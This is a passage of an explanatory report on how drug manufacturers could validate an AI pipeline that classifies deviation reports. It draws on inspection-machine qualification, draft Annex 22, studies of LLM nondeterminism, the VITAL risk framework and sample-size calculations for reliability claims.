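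The test also ignores vial E. The machine found the particle in that vial twice as often as the inspectors did, but it would have passed even if it had never found it. Because vial F doesn't count either, a machine that rejected every vial would score 100%. Manufacturers therefore need a separate limit on how many good vials the machine rejects. Posset and colleagues suggest a limit of 5–10% when qualifying human inspectors. According to *Automated Visual Inspection*, machines can easily reject too many because they detect much smaller particles than people can and may also reject vials with air bubbles.

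Bubbles could also inflate the detection rate at LEO Pharma. If a machine rejected a vial because of a bubble, and the vial also contained a particle, the rejection would count as a correct detection even though the machine had missed the particle. To rule this out, staff checked the saved images of rejected units. Fifty runs produced about 4,000 image sequences, so the company looked for a way to use fewer runs.

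It found one in tables that Knapp and a colleague, Abramson, had published. The tables give a constant, N, for each combination of human and expected machine efficiency. The minimum number of runs, at 95% confidence, is N divided by the number of units in the reject zone. If both efficiencies are 88%, N is 914, so a manufacturer with 80 units in the zone needs 914 ÷ 80 = 11.4 runs, rounded up to 12. With only 30 units, it needs 31. Lower efficiency also means more runs. At 75%, a manufacturer with 80 units in the zone needs 21.

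Manufacturers now use similar comparisons for machines based on deep learning. Ferrari, Zanarini and colleagues (2026) describe a system that inspects strips of plastic vials in *Integration of deep generative Anomaly Detection algorithm in high-speed industrial line*. They trained it only on good strips. It tries to reconstruct each image from what it has learned about normal ones, and rejects the product if the reconstruction differs too much from the original. The test kit had 141 defective and 120 good products, and the machine inspected each one ten times. A product counted as correctly classified if the machine was right at least seven times.

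By this measure the system was 96.4% accurate. The customer required it to do at least as well as human inspectors on the same kit, but the paper does not give the inspectors' score, so readers can't tell whether it passed or by how much.

This machine can reasonably be said to examine the same conditions as an inspector, although it does not look for particles or scratches the way an inspector does. Everything the inspector needs to see is in the vial, and the camera photographs the vial. The engineers can also view a heatmap of where the image and its reconstruction differ, which helps them tell whether the machine reacted to the defect or to a bubble.

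People still have several jobs after the machine has passed validation. Posset and colleagues recommend running a kit of known defects through the machine before and after every batch. Inspectors also examine a random sample of the vials the machine accepted from each batch. To revalidate the machine, the manufacturer can have people reinspect part of a batch, such as 5,000 units, by hand. If the machine can't tell a bubble from a particle, it can send the vial to a separate "grey channel", and staff inspect it again once any bubbles have had time to clear.

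### Releasing a batch on process data

In some cases, regulators let manufacturers drop a test of the finished product and rely on measurements from the production process. The oldest example is parametric release, which applies to drugs sterilised in their final sealed containers. Manufacturers traditionally test the sterility of these drugs by taking perhaps 20 containers from the batch and trying to grow microbes from their contents. This test is weak because, if one container in 1,000 is contaminated, a sample of 20 has about a 98% chance (0.999<sup>20</sup>) of including no contaminated containers.

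The steriliser's temperature and timing records can give much better evidence than a sterility test, because microbes die at a predictable rate in steam. Suppose each container starts with 100 microbes and every minute at 121°C kills 90% of those still alive. After two minutes, an average of one microbe per container survives. Six more minutes reduce this to one survivor per million containers, which is too rare for any practical sterility test to detect.

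Before manufacturers could use this calculation, they had to know how heat-resistant the microbes were, how many were present before sterilisation, and where the coldest spot in a fully loaded steriliser was. They also had to show that the containers stayed sealed afterwards. Parametric release does not work for drugs that are sterilised first and filled into containers later, since the temperature record can't show what got in during filling.

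Real-time release testing applies the same idea to other qualities. For example, a manufacturer may shine near-infrared light on tablets as they leave the press and estimate the amount of drug in them from the reflected light, instead of sending a few to the laboratory afterwards. The manufacturer must first establish how the reflected light relates to the drug content and check that this relationship holds when the raw materials vary. If the real-time results fail, international guidance does not let the manufacturer use a laboratory test of the finished tablets to release the batch instead. A person still certifies the batch.

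Several commenters on the 2008 amendment worried that human verification would discourage this kind of continuous measurement. The FDA replied that the two were compatible, and that even a validated system with real-time alarms needed a person to confirm that it was working as planned.

A manufacturer can calculate the number of surviving microbes from a steriliser's temperature record, but nobody knows of a measurement taken while an agent in the deviation pipeline is running that would let it calculate the probability of a wrong label. The model's confidence score might eventually serve this purpose, but the manufacturer would first have to show that the score predicted errors on its own reports, including reports from new sites. Until then, the manufacturer has to judge the pipeline by its results, as the Knapp test judges inspection machines.

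### Does the deviation pipeline examine "the same conditions"?

The operations in the FDA's 2008 paragraph don't include investigating deviations, so the manufacturer can't cite that paragraph as permission to remove the specialist. The manufacturer can still use the 1982 note as a standard of evidence.

The manufacturer would start by listing what the specialist checks. For a pressure drop in an isolator, this might include how far the pressure fell and for how long, whether product was on the line, and whether the same gauge has had problems before. Some of this is in the report and the batch record. The gauge's history may be in a maintenance log that the pipeline can't open, or only in the specialist's memory. In that case the pipeline fails the first part of the FDA's note, however accurate it has been so far. The manufacturer could give the pipeline access to the log and a way to send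 questions to the shift supervisor.

The pipeline may have access to a fact without using it. In a conventional program, an engineer can find the line of code that compares the pressure with the required minimum. A language model has no such line, and if it writes an explanation that mentions the pressure, that explanation may not describe what determined the label.

The manufacturer can find out more by changing one fact at a time. It might copy 100 reports of harmless pressure drops and change each copy to say that product was on the line. If the labels stay the same, they don't depend on whether product was exposed. The manufacturer should also change details that shouldn't matter, such as replacing the word "sterile" with a description of the same room. Bhandari's packaging-site tool, which relied on such words, would probably have failed this test. The manufacturer should also deliberately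 supply the previous batch's record to see whether the pipeline detects that the batch had finished an hour before the alarm.

The same conditions matter even if the pipeline's labels are accurate, because an accuracy figure describes only the mix of cases in the test. A classifier might do well in testing by learning that most high-risk reports come from one building, and continue to do well until a serious deviation happened somewhere else. A pipeline that responds to the pressure and to the product on the line has a better chance of handling a case unlike those before it.

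The guide's third condition is also harder to meet with an agent. In a conventional program, engineers can list the branching steps in advance and decide where to record a check. An agent may branch each time it chooses the next record to open, so the manufacturer would have to record far more than three or four checks per case.

### When nobody has measured the human reviewer

The second part of the FDA's note requires the pipeline to be at least as accurate as a person. The manufacturer can't show this if it has never measured how accurate its specialist is. Australia's Robodebt scheme also lacked a measurement of human accuracy.

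Makers of injectable drugs test their inspectors as well as their machines, so they know more about those inspectors than most organisations know about the people who read their deviation reports. Posset and colleagues recommend that new inspectors find every critical defect in a qualification kit, and that all inspectors requalify at least once a year. They also suggest a break of at least five minutes after every 30 minutes of inspection, and no more than four hours of inspection in total. The machine therefore has to match trained people working under good conditions.

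If a new production line has neither a qualified inspection machine nor qualified inspectors, the manufacturer must qualify the inspectors first and then use them to qualify the machine, according to *Questions & Answers*, a set of industry answers on semi-automated inspection. Draft Annex 22 would likewise require an AI model to perform at least as well as the process it replaces. According to Pharmaceutical Online, this means measuring how well people do the job today.

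The deviation pipeline's manufacturer still employs its specialist, so it can measure the baseline before removing the checkpoint. It could not copy the Knapp test exactly. An inspector who sees the same clear vial ten times will probably not recognise it, but a specialist will remember a report about a burst pipe, so ten readings by one specialist would not be independent. The manufacturer could instead ask ten qualified specialists to label each report once, and use the share who call it high-risk as the report's detection probability.

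The rule about the reject zone would also have to change. If only four of the ten specialists recognised a report as high-risk, the Knapp test would leave it out of the comparison. But those four may have spotted a contamination route that the others missed. Such reports should stay in the test, and a panel of experts should decide the correct label.

Matching the specialists' baseline may not be enough. Suppose the specialists miss 60 of the 200 high-risk reports a year. A pipeline that also missed 60 would satisfy the FDA's note, but the process would be cheaper and just as dangerous. A fixed minimum standard would prevent this. *Q&As on Automated Visual Inspection (AVI)* considers fixed criteria reasonable for machines when human inspectors have to meet them too. The manufacturer could require the deviation pipeline to do no worse than the specialists and to miss no more than a set number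 of high-risk reports. For a pipeline that never had a human reviewer, only the fixed minimum would be available.

If the manufacturer followed the FDA's 2008 model, it would also keep a specialist after the pipeline had passed. The specialist might run a set of reports with known labels through the pipeline each morning, check that it was retrieving the right batch records, and read a sample of the cases it had closed. This would take much less time than reading 40 reports a day, but the specialist would still need to know how to classify a deviation without the pipeline's help.

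## Computerised-system validation and the demand for repeatable behaviour

A comparison with specialists can show how accurately the deviation pipeline labels reports. The manufacturer must also show that it is using the same software it tested, that every function works, and that someone with authority approved it. Drug manufacturers do this through computerised-system validation (CSV), a method designed for programs that always return the same result for the same input.

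### The deviation pipeline in a conventional validation

Validation begins with a written statement of intended use. The manufacturer might write that the pipeline classifies reports from its filling and packaging sites, drafts corrective actions, closes low-risk cases and escalates the rest, and that it never releases a batch. The manufacturer then turns this statement into testable requirements. For example, "The pipeline reads the record of the batch that was on the line when the event happened" can pass or fail, while "The pipeline handles batch records correctly" is too vague to test.

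The team uses a risk assessment to decide how thoroughly to test each requirement. They ask what would happen if a function failed and whether anyone would notice in time. A clumsy sentence in a corrective action would do little harm. But if the system read the wrong batch record, it could close a serious case without anyone knowing, so reading records needs far more testing.

The testing itself has three stages:

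- Installation qualification confirms that the right components are in place. For the pipeline, these include the approved model version, its written instructions, its database connections and its access rights.
- Operational qualification tests each function across the range of conditions it should handle, including awkward ones such as a missing record.
- Performance qualification tests the whole process under routine conditions, with real reports arriving at the usual rate.

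A traceability matrix then links every requirement to a risk and a test. Part of the pipeline's matrix might look like this:

| Requirement | What could go wrong | Stage | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the approved model and instructions are in use | An untested model labels the reports | Installation | Compare installed versions with the approved list |
| The pipeline reads the record of the batch on the line at the time | It wrongly concludes that no product was exposed | Operational | Submit 50 events that happened within an hour of a batch change |
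| It escalates a report if the batch record is missing | It closes a case without evidence | Operational | Withhold the record in 20 cases |
| It closes no more than an agreed number of high-risk reports as low-risk | Contaminated product reaches patients | Performance | Run it on real reports that experts have already classified |

The matrix lets a reader spot missing tests before the pipeline goes live, such as when the intended use includes packaging sites but no row lists a test of packaging reports. Finally, the quality unit reviews the results, including any failed tests, and decides whether to approve the system. This unit is the part of a drug manufacturer with legal authority to approve or reject procedures and product.

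Most of this works for an agent as well as for any other program. The first problem arises in operational qualification, where a traditional test script specifies an input, a series of steps and the expected result. Burugupalli and colleagues note that CSV still relies on such scripts. An agent may open the same records in a different order each time, so a script that prescribed the order would fail good runs. If the script checked only the final label, it would pass a run that used the wrong batch record but happened to get the label right.

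The manufacturer can instead test a condition that every acceptable run must meet. Whatever route the agent takes, it must open the record of the batch whose start and end times include the event. The manufacturer also has to run the same case many times, because one successful run does not guarantee the next.

### What the FDA changed for medical devices

Traditional CSV can produce a lot of paperwork for functions that pose little risk to anyone. For medical device makers, the FDA's *Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality Management System Software* (2026) ties the amount of testing to the harm a failure could cause. The guidance, issued on 3 February 2026, replaces a section of the agency's 2002 software guidance. It covers software that device makers use in production or in their quality systems, including AI tools. It is not binding, and it does not cover drug manufacturing.

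The FDA classes a function as "high process risk" if its failure could foreseeably cause a quality problem that compromises safety. "Foreseeably" is broader than "probably", because a power cut may be unlikely in any given week, but a manufacturer can foresee one over the life of the system. High-risk functions need more evidence than all others. For the others, the manufacturer can rely partly on work the supplier has already done.

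The agency also accepts unscripted testing, in which testers choose their own actions. A tester who knows that night-shift staff often leave out the batch number can test a report that lacks one without first writing a formal script. This is useful for agents because nobody can list in advance every route an agent might take, although the tester would still need to record what happened.

Two of the FDA's examples show how a human check affects the risk rating. In the first, software orders materials and delivers them to the production line, and a qualified person checks them before use. The software might deliver the wrong material, but the person should reject it, so the manufacturer rates the risk as intermediate. In the second, the software also checks the materials, and no qualified person looks at them before use. The same mistake could then compromise safety, so the manufacturer rates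 the risk as high.

The deviation pipeline would change category in the same way if the guidance applied to it. The FDA lists the routing of corrective actions among functions that generally are not high-risk, but it classes software that judges a product or process "with limited or no additional human awareness or review" as high-risk. The pipeline does both, so its owner should assess the two functions separately. The routing would need relatively little testing whether or not the specialist stayed, but the classification would need much more if the specialist left. However, the example assumes that the qualified person would catch the wrong material, and the medical trials show that this assumption can be unsafe when a reviewer sees the machine's answer first.

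### What draft Annex 22 asks for

European regulators have drafted rules specifically for AI in drug manufacturing. PIC/S's *Annex 22*, which went out for consultation in July 2025, would supplement the EU's existing annex on computerised systems. The six-page draft covers models trained on data and used in "critical" applications, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity.

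The manufacturer would first describe the model's "input sample space", the full range of data it should handle, including rare variations. A specialist in the process would be responsible for this description and approve it before acceptance testing. For the pipeline, the description would have to cover both two-line and long reports, reports by temporary staff, and deviations that affect two batches at once.

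The manufacturer would then divide the inputs into subgroups, for example by site, equipment or severity of defect. The test data must include every subgroup, with enough cases in each for adequate statistical confidence. Bhandari's client would probably have found its packaging problem this way before anyone used the tool. An overall accuracy figure could have hidden the problem, particularly if most reports came from the sterile site.

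An acceptance criterion is a performance threshold that the manufacturer fixes before testing. Fixing it in advance would prevent a manufacturer from finding that the pipeline missed 12% of high-risk reports and then deciding that 12% was acceptable. The draft lets the criteria differ between subgroups, but the manufacturer may not set them below what the existing process achieves.

The draft also discourages generated test data, such as data from another AI model, and calls for a full justification of any use. The manufacturer would therefore have to justify using altered reports to test whether the pipeline detects exposed product. It would have a good reason, since real reports rarely come in pairs that differ by a single fact. It could use the altered reports to study the pipeline's behaviour and real ones to estimate its error rate.

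The draft's section on explainability requires the manufacturer to record which input features contributed to a decision and to review them before approving the test results. It suggests heat maps for images and two techniques, SHAP and LIME, that estimate how much each part of the input affected the output. If the word "sterile" often ranked among the top features, a reviewer might ask how the model would handle a report from packaging.

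Each classification would also come with a confidence score where possible, and the model might return "undecided" instead of a label when the score is very low. Suppose the pipeline's classifier would mislabel 20 of the 200 high-risk reports each year, and 14 of those errors have scores below 0.9. If another 1,486 reports also score below 0.9, sending everything under that threshold to a person would prevent 14 dangerous errors and add about six reports to read each working day. The other six errors would still go through because their scores are 0.9 or higher.

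A confidence threshold can't help much if the model gives wrong answers high scores. Drapeau (2026), in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, points out that a language model's probability for the next word is not an estimate of whether a statement is true. He also objects to relying on explanations, because a language model's account of its own reasons is only more generated text. Manufacturers therefore have good reason not to rely on thresholds or explanations until they have tested them. They could, for example, check at each site whether labels with a score of 0.95 are right about 95% of the time.

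### Human review in exchange for less testing

Two clauses of the draft deal with models that only advise a person. Clause 3.3 applies where a human operator makes the decision and "the effort to test such model has been diminished". The manufacturer must include the operator's responsibility in the description of the intended use, and monitor the operator's training and consistency as it would for any other manual process. Clause 10.5 requires the manufacturer to keep records of the operator's review. Depending on how critical the process is and how well the manufacturer has tested the model, the operator may have to review or test every output.

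Bhandari, writing in Pharmaceutical Online, describes this as accepting less testing in exchange for monitored human review. The draft allows lighter testing only where a human makes the decision. It does not cover what happens when the manufacturer later removes that person, but it fairly clearly implies that the manufacturer must then meet the ordinary testing requirements in full.

Suppose the manufacturer originally tested its classifier on 200 reports, few of them from packaging, because a specialist was going to read every label. That test may have been enough at the time, but it is not enough for a pipeline that closes cases without human review, even if the specialist has since approved 5,000 labels. Those approvals can't serve as correct answers in a new test without further checking, because the specialist saw each proposed label and may have accepted some wrong ones. The draft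 requires a process for checking test labels that ensures "a very high degree of correctness", and suggests independent verification by several experts.

Neither clause specifies how far testing can be reduced when a person reviews the model's output. A reviewer who catches 90% of a model's errors should justify a larger reduction than one who catches 30%, so the manufacturer needs to know what share of errors the specialist catches. Drapeau proposes testing reviewers on particular failures, such as an invented reference or an altered fact, under realistic time pressure. In his scheme, a person qualifies to use a particular version of a system for a particular task, and has to requalify if the version or the task changes.

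His model is the aseptic process simulation, in which operators in a sterile plant carry out the whole filling process with a liquid that microbes can grow in, instead of the drug. If microbes grow, the run fails, whether the cause was the room or the operator's technique, so the test covers the people and the equipment together. Testing the deviation pipeline this way is sensible while the specialist is still there, but the manufacturer would have to test it again without the specialist before removing the checkpoint.

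### Why the draft excludes models that vary

The draft excludes three kinds of model from critical applications: models that keep learning during use, models that might give different outputs for identical inputs, and generative AI, including large language models. Manufacturers could still use language models in non-critical work, with a qualified person responsible for making sure the outputs are suitable.

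Clauses 3.3 and 10.5 apply only to models already within the draft's scope, so adding a specialist would not make a language model acceptable in a critical application. Drapeau treats the two clauses as the answer to the problem of generative AI because they put a qualified person at the point of decision. That approach may be a good one for the final text, but the draft does not permit it.

The draft does not give reasons for the exclusion. Its wording suggests an argument along these lines:

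1. A test shows what a system did with certain inputs on the day of the test.
2. A manufacturer can rely on that result in production only if the system will respond to the same inputs in the same way.
3. A model that keeps learning may have changed since the test, and a probabilistic model may respond differently even if it hasn't changed.
4. Generative models belong to one of these groups.
5. Critical applications need test results that the manufacturer can rely on.
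6. Therefore, manufacturers should not use any of these models in critical applications.

The argument works well against models that keep learning. If a model updates itself in March, a test from January was run on a model that no longer exists. The manufacturer could stop the learning, test the new version and then put it into use, but it would then be using a series of fixed models.

The second premise is too strong for a probabilistic model that does not change. A test can estimate how often the model will be wrong, even though it can't predict the answer on a particular occasion, and the estimate still applies the next day. The premise also offers less protection than it seems to. The pipeline needs to handle new reports correctly, and a guarantee about identical inputs would hardly ever apply because almost all of its 10,000 reports a year will differ from the test reports in some way.

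### A repeatable model and a variable one

Two invented classifiers show how far repeatability can differ from reliability.

Model A always gives the same label to the same text. It labels a report high-risk if the operator writes that the isolator pressure "fell" while vials were open, but low-risk if the operator writes that it "dipped". If 40 of the 200 high-risk reports a year concern pressure and one operator in ten writes "dipped", Model A will miss four high-risk reports every year.

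Model B sometimes gives different labels to the same text, but extensive testing shows that it mislabels a high-risk report only once in 1,000 runs. With 200 such reports a year, it will miss one about every five years.

Model B is clearly safer, but the draft excludes it and lets Model A proceed to testing. Model A should then fail, because the test data must include common and rare variations, the test must show that the model copes with new data, and reviewers would see that a single verb had changed the label. In that case, the draft's other requirements protect the patient, and the manufacturer could apply all of them to Model B as well.

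The case for Model B depends on how its errors are spread. An average error rate of one in 1,000 could mean that every high-risk report has the same small chance of a wrong label. It could also mean that the model labels 198 of the 200 reports correctly every time and has a 10% chance of missing each of the other two. If those two always come from the same production line, that line has a serious problem that the average doesn't show. The manufacturer therefore needs results for each subgroup, and should run each test report several times to find those whose labels change between runs.

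Variation between runs can help catch errors. The pipeline could label each report three times and escalate it unless all three labels agree. If a report has a 10% chance of being mislabelled on each run, and the runs err independently, the chance that all three labels are wrong is 0.1<sup>3</sup>, or one in 1,000. Running Model A three times would not catch errors, because it would make the same mistake each time.

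### Making a language model repeatable

A language model doesn't have to give different outputs for the same input. It generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and scores every possible token at each step. Most applications choose partly at random among the high-scoring tokens, but developers can set the "temperature" to zero so that the model always takes the token with the highest score.

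In practice, the output may still change. Computers round results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A server usually processes several customers' requests together, and the number of requests can affect the order of the additions. If two tokens have almost equal scores, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the output may then differ.

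Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab demonstrated this in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). They gave a large open model, Qwen3-235B, the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 began with the same 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The researchers then rewrote the calculations so that the number of simultaneous requests no longer affected the order of additions, and all 1,000 answers were identical. The repeatable method was slower. In a test on a smaller model, an improved version of it took 42 seconds to do a job that normally took 26.

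So an open model that a manufacturer ran on its own computers could meet the draft's definition of a deterministic model. The argument's fourth premise would then be false for that model, but the draft would still exclude it because it is a language model.

For an agent, the manufacturer would need to keep more than the model constant. Between runs, someone might amend the batch record, or a database might return its search results in a different order. To repeat a run exactly, the manufacturer would have to save everything the agent retrieved and every response from its tools.

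Repeatability would still be useful. If the pipeline wrongly closed a case, investigators could reproduce the error and change one thing at a time to find the cause. If the manufacturer changed the model's instructions and reran the old cases, any labels that changed would be due to the new instructions and not to chance.

Making the output repeatable wouldn't make the labels correct. Suppose a classifier that returns a single word stops sampling its label and always takes the higher-scoring one. It will now always be right on reports it used to label correctly nine times out of ten, and always wrong on those it used to get wrong nine times out of ten. The pipeline would also lose the warning that disagreement between runs can give.

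### Do drug makers not already validate processes that vary?

Tablets always vary slightly in weight, and drug makers have never had to eliminate that variation. Under the FDA's 2011 guidance on process validation, manufacturers should understand where variation comes from, measure it, work out how it affects the product, and control it in proportion to the risk. Before selling a product, they must take enough samples to have statistical confidence in its quality, both within and between batches.

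A manufacturer can validate a tablet press without being able to predict the exact weight of the next tablet. Suppose the tablets weigh 250 mg on average, with a standard deviation of 2 mg, and the acceptable range is 240–260 mg. The limits are five standard deviations from the average, so if the weights follow a normal distribution, only about one tablet in 1.7 million will fall outside them.

Drug makers accept variation in checking as well as in production. Pharmaceutical Online's *Controls For Retrieval-Augmented Generation In GxP* uses visual inspection to show how the industry could handle probabilistic AI. Manufacturers measured detection probabilities even though an inspector could give different verdicts on the same vial. Drapeau adds that laboratory tests using living cells also vary, as do the people who run them. In his view, validation has always been a claim that tomorrow's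 process will resemble the tested one closely enough for the evidence to remain valid.

The best reply is that language models are harder to characterise than tablet presses. A press obeys well-understood mechanics, so if it works at two speeds, an engineer can reasonably expect it to work at a speed between them, and a small change in the powder usually causes a small change in tablet weight. Deviation reports have no comparable scale. "Product was on the line" and "no product was on the line" differ by one short word and can require opposite labels, while two reports that share few words may describe the same event. If a model labels two reports correctly, an engineer has no similar basis for predicting how it will label a third.

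Drapeau thinks random output is only part of the problem with generative AI. A manufacturer using it, unlike one using a tablet press, may also face training data it can't inspect, confidence scores it can't trust, answers whose reasons it can't reconstruct, and model changes the vendor makes without notice.

This reply is a strong objection to a pipeline that depends on a vendor's model, but almost none of it concerns randomness. A language model that gave identical answers every time would still have unknown training data and be sensitive to small changes of wording. An image classifier that the draft allows could also fail unpredictably on an unusual picture. The reply therefore supports a rule against models that the manufacturer can't characterise or keep unchanged. That rule would exclude some repeatable models and admit some variable ones.

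A ban on probabilistic models has a practical advantage. An inspector can run the same input several times and check whether the output changes, but judging whether a manufacturer understands its model's errors takes much more time and expertise. This may be a reason for caution among regulators who have little experience with these systems, but it isn't evidence that every model whose output varies is unfit for critical work.

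### The dispute over the draft

The industry objected to more than the treatment of randomness. ISPE (2025) asked regulators to allow learning, probabilistic and generative models in critical applications if the manufacturer had evaluated them rigorously and could justify the risk. It also objected to dividing all uses into critical and non-critical, because risk is a matter of degree. International quality guidance already divides models into three levels by their impact on the product.

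ISPE also complained that the draft never explains what a "direct impact" is. As long as the specialist makes the decision in the deviation pipeline, the manufacturer might argue that the model has only an indirect impact and that its use is non-critical. That argument becomes very hard to defend once the pipeline closes cases alone. Removing the checkpoint could therefore increase the testing required and also move the pipeline into the category from which the draft excludes language models.

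ISPE also argued that common measures of classification do not suit generated text. It suggested alternatives, including the Brier score, which measures how well a model's stated probabilities match what happens. For one prediction, the score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so a lower score is better. A model that gives a 90% probability that a report is high-risk scores (0.9 − 1)<sup>2</sup> = 0.01 if it is and (0.9 − 0)<sup>2</sup> = 0.81 if it isn't. The score would be useful for setting the pipeline's confidence threshold, but the pipeline also produces a plain label, so the manufacturer can still count how many high-risk reports it misses.

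Under the draft rule, a model must match the process it replaces. ISPE wanted this to apply only where the two can be compared, because AI may change the process so much that nothing comparable remains. That may be true of some processes, but the deviation pipeline's manufacturer could hardly make that argument while its specialist is still classifying the same reports. ISPE also proposed replacing routine human review of every output with automated monitoring that flags unusual outputs to experts. This would reduce the reviewer's workload, but it might not have flagged the labels at Bhandari's packaging site, since each one looked normal.

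The European Medicines Agency (EMA), whose inspectors' working group is drafting the annex, has moved somewhat closer to the industry's position. O'Connell (2026) interviewed the group's chair, Brendan Cuddy, for *What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP*. Cuddy said the drafters had to decide whether to stop classifying models as deterministic or probabilistic and instead consider how a model affects patients and products, and how a manufacturer can reduce the risk.

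The agency held a workshop about this on 30 June and 1 July 2026. EMA's *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026) listed representatives of industry associations to lead all six topics on the first day, which was open to the public online. The drafting group met privately on the second day. Much of the discussion was to concern guardrails, which are controls around a model that limit what it can do. In the deviation pipeline, a guardrail might be an ordinary program that keeps a case open if the event falls outside the times in the batch record.

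EMA's *Good manufacturing practice* lists the questions for the experts. Several bear directly on pipelines without reviewers:

- How reliably can guardrails prevent or detect invented data and wrong recommendations?
- How much human oversight is still necessary when guardrails are in place?
- What evidence would show that a guardrail works, and how can a manufacturer keep it effective when the underlying model changes?
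- Are there critical decisions for which no combination of guardrails and oversight would be enough?

If regulators answered the last question by requiring a human reviewer for certain decisions, better test results would not allow a pipeline to make those decisions without review. EMA also asked whether the effort needed to control a generative model could become so great that a manufacturer should not use one. For instance, a manufacturer might find that it had written so many rules around its language model that a conventional program could make the decision.

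The exclusion of language models from critical applications is not yet in force, because the annex that proposes it has taken longer than planned. By February, EMA had counted about 1,300 comments on the draft and hoped to publish a final version by the end of the year (EMA, 2026). EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026), from a meeting on 16 June, give early 2027 instead. That date fits the working group's plan, which Drapeau reports, to send the European Commission a final text in the last quarter of 2026. In early November, Bhandari still described the annex as a consultation draft whose wording could change.

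### Validating the trajectory

If the final annex allows agents in critical work, manufacturers will need a way to test systems that can reach the same result by different routes. Burugupalli and colleagues designed VITAL for this purpose, although mainly for drug development and clinical trials. In its four layers, the organisation defines the use and its risks, establishes basic controls, tests the agent's behaviour, and documents the evidence. Because the tests cover the steps the agent takes, they can catch a run in which the deviation pipeline retrieved the wrong batch record and still produced a sensible label.

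The amount of evidence depends on a risk score. The organisation first places the agent on a ladder from 1 to 10. Retrieving information is at 1, making a recommendation at 5, carrying out actions approved in advance at 7, and planning and executing steps towards a goal at 8. A system that changes its own behaviour over time is at 10. The organisation then multiplies this base risk by three factors:

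**risk score = base risk × reversibility × transparency × patient impact**

The factors for reversibility and transparency range from 1, for actions that are easy to undo or understand, to 1.5. Patient impact ranges from 1 to 3. Scores below 5 are low, those from 5 up to 10 are moderate, those from 10 up to 20 are high, those from 20 up to 35 are very high, and those above 35 are critical.

One worked example is a system that studies how common a disease is and how doctors treat it. It plans its own analysis, so its base risk is 8. People can easily reject or rerun its results and can reconstruct its steps, so the first two factors are both 1. Its conclusions may affect patients indirectly, which gives a factor of 1.25. The score is 8 × 1 × 1 × 1.25 = 10, just enough for the high category.

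Burugupalli and colleagues describe the multipliers as illustrative, with no empirical basis, and they tested the effect of changing them. With a narrower set of values, the factor for indirect patient impact falls from 1.25 to 1.1, and the same system scores 8.8, which is only moderate. Three of the four example systems moved down a category. An organisation that wanted to do less testing could therefore justify it by choosing smaller multipliers, without making the system any safer.

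VITAL's minimum categories give some protection against this. Any system that acts autonomously at level 7 or above and whose actions are critical to patient safety counts as critical, whatever its score. The deviation pipeline would probably count as critical, since it closes cases itself and a wrong closure could let a contaminated batch reach patients.

The framework also treats human review differently from the FDA's device guidance, where a qualified person's check can lower a function's risk rating. In VITAL, the organisation scores the risk before it considers controls such as human approval, based on what the agent could do if those controls failed. If the deviation pipeline is technically able to close a case, the manufacturer should score it as a system that closes cases, even while a specialist still approves each one. Removing the specialist would then not cause a sudden jump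 in testing, because the manufacturer would have tested for unreviewed operation from the start. The manufacturer would account for the specialist's review later, when it assesses the risk that remains after controls.

That assessment has to consider which of the agent's steps the reviewer sees. A specialist who sees only the deviation report and the proposed label can reject an implausible label but cannot tell that the agent read the wrong batch record. Burugupalli and colleagues count oversight as effective only if the reviewer has enough information, authority and time to prevent the harm.

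Their four applications can't show whether the framework would work for a pipeline with no reviewer, because people make the final decision in all four. Two are based on real AstraZeneca systems and two are illustrative. For each, the researchers assigned a score and derived a list of tests and documents from it. They did not check whether systems that passed later made fewer serious errors, and they acknowledge that the applications do not establish how well VITAL validates systems. They plan to study three to five systems over 12–18 months, measuring whether independent assessors put the same system in the same risk category and how many known types of failure the tests detect.

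## How many test cases a reliability claim needs

How many test cases each subgroup needs under draft Annex 22 depends on the failure rate the manufacturer wants to rule out.

Engineers usually define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a stated time under stated conditions. The deviation pipeline decides each case separately, so a probability of failure per decision is more useful. A failure means closing a high-risk report as low-risk. The intended use sets the conditions, such as which sites send reports and which model version reads them.

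Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, argue that the classical definition fits agents badly. An agent can reach the right answer by an unsafe route, nobody can list every task it may meet, and the software around it keeps changing. A narrow intended use solves part of this problem, because the manufacturer can define what counts as a failure and which reports are in scope. The test conditions must still resemble the real ones. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) compares 16 models on the same tasks with and without hazards in the environment. For the five models that did best without hazards, the success rate fell from 92.9% to 46.3% when hazards were present, so a success rate is hard to interpret without knowing the test conditions.

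### What a test without failures shows

If the pipeline misses each high-risk report with probability *p*, the chance that it gets *n* in a row right is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With a miss rate of 14%, it would get 20 in a row right about one time in 20. With a rate of 5%, it would do so more than a third of the time. A clean run of 20 is therefore fairly good evidence against a miss rate above 14%, but almost none against a rate of 5%.

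To find the highest miss rate that a clean test leaves open at 95% confidence, set the chance of a clean run to 5% and solve for *p*:

**(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup> ≈ 3/*n***

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. The table applies the formula to the pipeline, where 2% of reports are high-risk.

| High-risk reports tested, none missed | Highest miss rate still plausible | Misses a year at that rate | Unselected reports needed |
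|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 28 | 1,000 |
| 59 | 5% | 10 | 2,950 |
| 299 | 1% | 2 | 14,950 |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 1 every five years | 149,750 |

If the pipeline correctly labelled all 1,000 reports in a test, the manufacturer could claim an overall error rate below 0.3%. But about 980 of those reports would be low-risk, and with only 20 others, the miss rate could still be as high as about 14%. To lower that limit to 1%, the manufacturer would need about 15,000 unselected reports, or a year and a half's supply.

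The manufacturer can still claim a miss rate below 1% after a miss, but it needs a larger test. It could permit one miss in 473 high-risk reports, or two in 628, as long as it chooses the test size and the number of permitted misses beforehand. A strict test also fails many good systems. A pipeline with a true miss rate of 0.5% would have only a 22% chance of getting through 299 high-risk reports without a miss, and a 39% chance of passing the test that permits two misses in 628.

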